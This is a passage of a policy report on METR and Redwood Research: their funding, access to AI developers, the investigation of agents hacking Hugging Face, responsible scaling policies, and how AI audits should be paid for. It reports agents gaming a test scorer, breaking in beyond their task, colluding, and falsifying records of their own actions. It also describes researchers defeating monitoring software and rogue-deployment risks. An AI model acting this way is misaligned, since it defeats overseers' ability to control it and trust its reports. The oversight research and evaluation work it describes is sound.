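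METR takes no money from AI companies. Under its current rule, described in METR's *Why donate?*, it also refuses gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR was previously open to donations from such employees, Barnes said in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The stricter rule could be expensive, because Anthropic's employees are about to become some of the field's richest donors. METR still has a link to AI fortunes through grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

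METR accepts free use of the companies' models for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Barnes counted this among METR's conflicting incentives.

Redwood Research, founded in 2021, works mainly on AI control. Its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists an early control experiment among the organisation's most important work. The researchers used GPT-4 to play a model trying to slip hidden flaws into computer programs. A weaker, more trusted model read the programs and flagged the most suspicious ones, and people checked a limited number of those.

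Redwood relies heavily on one donor. In September 2026 Stan reported that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient puts the figure at more than $70 million over two years, so the $36 million may be one year's share.

### What developers showed METR

METR has much more access now than in its early years. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an old METR statement that it had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and others on informal pre-release tests, but had no formal arrangements or promises of access.

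In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information about how staff used them. METR wanted to know whether agents could start running by themselves inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission, which it calls a rogue deployment. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down.

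A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But current models do their hardest thinking in writing, where a monitor can read it, and METR judged that the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Someone with only public access to Anthropic's models could not have learned either of these things.

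The four companies also allowed more editorial independence than in earlier projects, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. In October 2026 it described similar tests at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. On 5 November METR published a review of Anthropic's public statements about the risks of automating its own research.

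Donor-funded evaluators can therefore do some of the work that CAISI no longer publishes, as long as developers cooperate.

### The Hugging Face investigation

On 28 July 2026 METR proposed a way for outside researchers to investigate serious misbehaviour by AI agents and try to find out what drove it and how training produced it (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The next day METR agreed with OpenAI to investigate the largest known case, the break-in at Hugging Face earlier that month.

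OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to do the analysis but limited the dates they could examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and answered seven agreed questions. Six of the questions were close to ones METR had proposed, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

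At first the team had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader one, which brought the total to about 1,300. The team also studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. To find out how much was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

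The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity skills test, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined the attack. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its programs were impossible to break into by the required method. Agents with an impossible task had no honest way to pass, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

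OpenAI had said in July that its agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, The Decoder reported, but the investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked. If so, hiding the solutions more carefully would not prevent a similar attack. The investigators also found that agents had studied how to falsify the records of their own actions and, in about 7% of the transcripts, had successfully tried it on a small scale.

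Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the three investigators could not read them all in six days. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

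They also could not query the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI said that even its own researchers could not use it. The agreement also excluded some of the most important questions in METR's proposal, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

### OpenAI's control over the investigation

OpenAI could have refused to let the investigators in. The West Virginia University engineers who tested Volkswagen's emissions could rent its cars without the company's permission, but outside investigators need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or the records of a private test. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) argues that American lawmakers have yet to decide how to handle serious incidents during testing and training that pose no imminent danger of catastrophe.

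OpenAI could also remove any information from the report that was not already public, although it agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. In response, METR and Redwood negotiated a statement at the front of the report that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those the report notes.

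METR acknowledges that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but a reader can't tell which sentences would have been blunter if OpenAI had been obliged to cooperate.

Some readers thought these terms disqualified the report. One critic, commenting on the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wrote that nobody should call it independent, because METR's and Redwood's access to future incidents was "entirely dependent on OpenAI's goodwill". The same critic praised the investigators and suggested powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI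 had twice invited the team back when the data proved inadequate.

The critics are right that OpenAI held the power. But the investigators used their limited access to correct OpenAI's account of the motive, and they disclosed the restrictions in enough detail for others to criticise them. A report from OpenAI alone would have been less credible and harder to check.

OpenAI also provided free use of its models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000, or nearly six times the grant for the research that exposed Volkswagen. METR could have paid for this from its $71 million, but OpenAI let the team process ten times as much text per minute, a speed METR could not have bought.

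The report soon reached lawmakers. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that Cotra was due to brief senators at a private meeting on 16 September. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley had separately sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack. Unlike METR, a Senate committee can subpoena documents if a company does not answer.

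### From a proposal to a legal duty

METR has had a wider influence through its proposal, published on 26 September 2023 when it was still ARC Evals, that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". A developer would state how capable its models could become before its existing safeguards were inadequate, and would test for the relevant capabilities as the models improved. If a model reached that limit before better safeguards were ready, the developer would stop building or releasing more capable models until they were. For example, a company might decide that it needed much stronger security against theft before it trained a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

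Anthropic had published such a policy a week earlier, but its announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the broader framework and inspiring the company's approach. This is the best evidence of METR's influence at any step, because Anthropic could have kept the credit. OpenAI adopted a similar policy in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR says that many developers have adopted policies built on its idea, which is plausible, though each company also had its own safety staff and could see what its competitors were doing.

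The British government was promoting the idea too. Before its AI summit in November 2023, it asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and issued guidance in which "responsible capability scaling" was the first item. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. This is close to METR's proposal, though METR isn't credited in the text. UK AISI's chief scientist had checked the technical wording. The promise required little extra from companies that already had such policies. By February 2025, METR's list of published policies included those of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

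The EU's July 2025 code of practice gave these frameworks legal weight. The AI Act already required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code describes one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter must write a framework and set criteria for acceptable risk. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting developers, academics and campaigners. METR has a contract with the European AI Office, which shows that officials value its advice. METR's public description of the contract gives no start date, so the contract isn't evidence that METR shaped the code.

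California followed in September 2025 with SB 53, a law that requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December and said it built on California's approach. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

| | Who needs a framework | Outside testing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies that signed | To consider "as appropriate" | None in law |
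| EU code, 2025 | Signatories with the most capable models | Expected, with exceptions | Fines under the AI Act |
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers with revenue above $500m | Must disclose how they use it | Up to $1m per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large frontier developers | Similar to California | Up to $1m, then $3m for later violations |

California's law might have contained something similar without METR. In 2024 the state legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols for the most expensive models. Campaign groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, sponsored the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, said the new law would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. A company that already publishes a framework has a commercial reason to want its rivals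 to be required to do the same.

METR's influence on Anthropic is well documented, but the idea then spread through companies, governments and campaigners until METR was only one of several sources. The strongest part of the proposal also weakened as it spread. Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own thresholds and can change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. California can punish a company for breaking its own rules, but the law does not set a level of danger at which the company must stop.

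### The university report behind SB 53

A group led by academics had a more direct effect on SB 53. After his veto in 2024, Newsom asked for advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They published a draft of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version that June. The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and testing, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harmful incidents, and that outside researchers have legal protection when they test models in good faith.

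At the time, Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, had a modest bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan a public computing centre. In July 2025 he added the requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. His office said the expanded bill was based on the working group's recommendations. The law's introduction mentions the group, and when Newsom signed the law, his office called it responsive to the group's report.

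Few cases of research influencing law are so well documented, but politicians also had reasons to advertise the connection. Newsom had already vetoed one of Wiener's bills, and he would have found it hard to object to advice he had requested. Wiener had wanted rules for frontier models before the report existed, so the report probably did more to determine what kind of bill Newsom would accept than to persuade Wiener that California needed one.

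Lawmakers did not adopt all of its advice. SB 53 gives outside researchers no legal protection for testing models. An earlier version would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote. Developers now have to say how they use outside evaluators, and a company that uses none can comply by saying so.

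### Audits and pledges

Illinois will go further by requiring audits of developers' compliance from 2028. The value of these audits will depend on what auditors are allowed to see. An auditor who only checks that a company has a framework and holds the meetings it describes could miss a dangerous model. To judge whether the company's tests are any good, the auditor would need access like METR's, including to unreleased models and records from monitoring systems.

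California's registry of auditors addresses a different problem, which is that a developer can seek an easy audit from an inexperienced or friendly firm. A state that keeps a register can require auditors to show their competence and declare their ties to developers. But registration doesn't give an auditor clients or the right to enter a company.

The developers made broader promises in September 2026. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic had already tried a version of this with the METR researcher's three-week visit. A continuing presence should be better than a visit, since it is harder for a company to prepare for. But the pledges are voluntary, so either company could withdraw its own, perhaps just when the evaluators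 find something embarrassing.

At the end of that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press reported that President Trump described it as a way for companies to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that breaks it might lose the president's favour, which could matter more than a small fine, but that risk protects the public only if the president wants strict audits.

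Congress could replace these arrangements with a national law. The industry coalition Chamber of Progress has called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards when it meets in January 2027 (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). A federal law could extend audits to the whole country, but it could also override state laws and require less than Illinois does.

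### Who should pay the auditor

When METR investigates a company today, METR's donors pay the salaries and the company provides free use of its models. The same would apply to any METR staff who took up the embedded posts, unless METR changed its rules. Under the White House accord, each company would presumably pay its own external auditor. Developers will probably pay in Illinois too, unless the state sets up a fund, since companies normally pay for audits the law requires.

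Charging developers for evaluations has advantages. Apollo Research, another AI evaluator, hopes in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that the field will model itself on larger, well-established industries, and in accounting the audited company pays. Three investigators needed six days and about $400,000 of computing to study roughly one week of agents' behaviour at one company. Donors could pay for a few such projects, but regular audits of every frontier developer would cost much more, and the donors might lose their money in a crash. Developers can afford the fees, and it seems fair to charge them for checking risks they create.

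The objection is that an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. It also required independent members of a company's board to hire the auditor, and created a body to inspect audit firms, funded by a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers.

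An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a more thorough solution. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

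The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to the source of the money. AI audits also depend more on judgement than pollution readings do, and would be harder to repeat. But the design could be adapted. Developers could pay a compulsory fee into a fund, and a state agency could choose the auditors and send a second team to check some of their work.

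Such a fund would also make it easier for the most cautious evaluators to take part. If Illinois leaves each developer to hire its own auditor, METR will have to start taking company money, work unpaid or leave the audits to others. METR already accepts public money from Britain and the EU, and could probably take a fee from Illinois.
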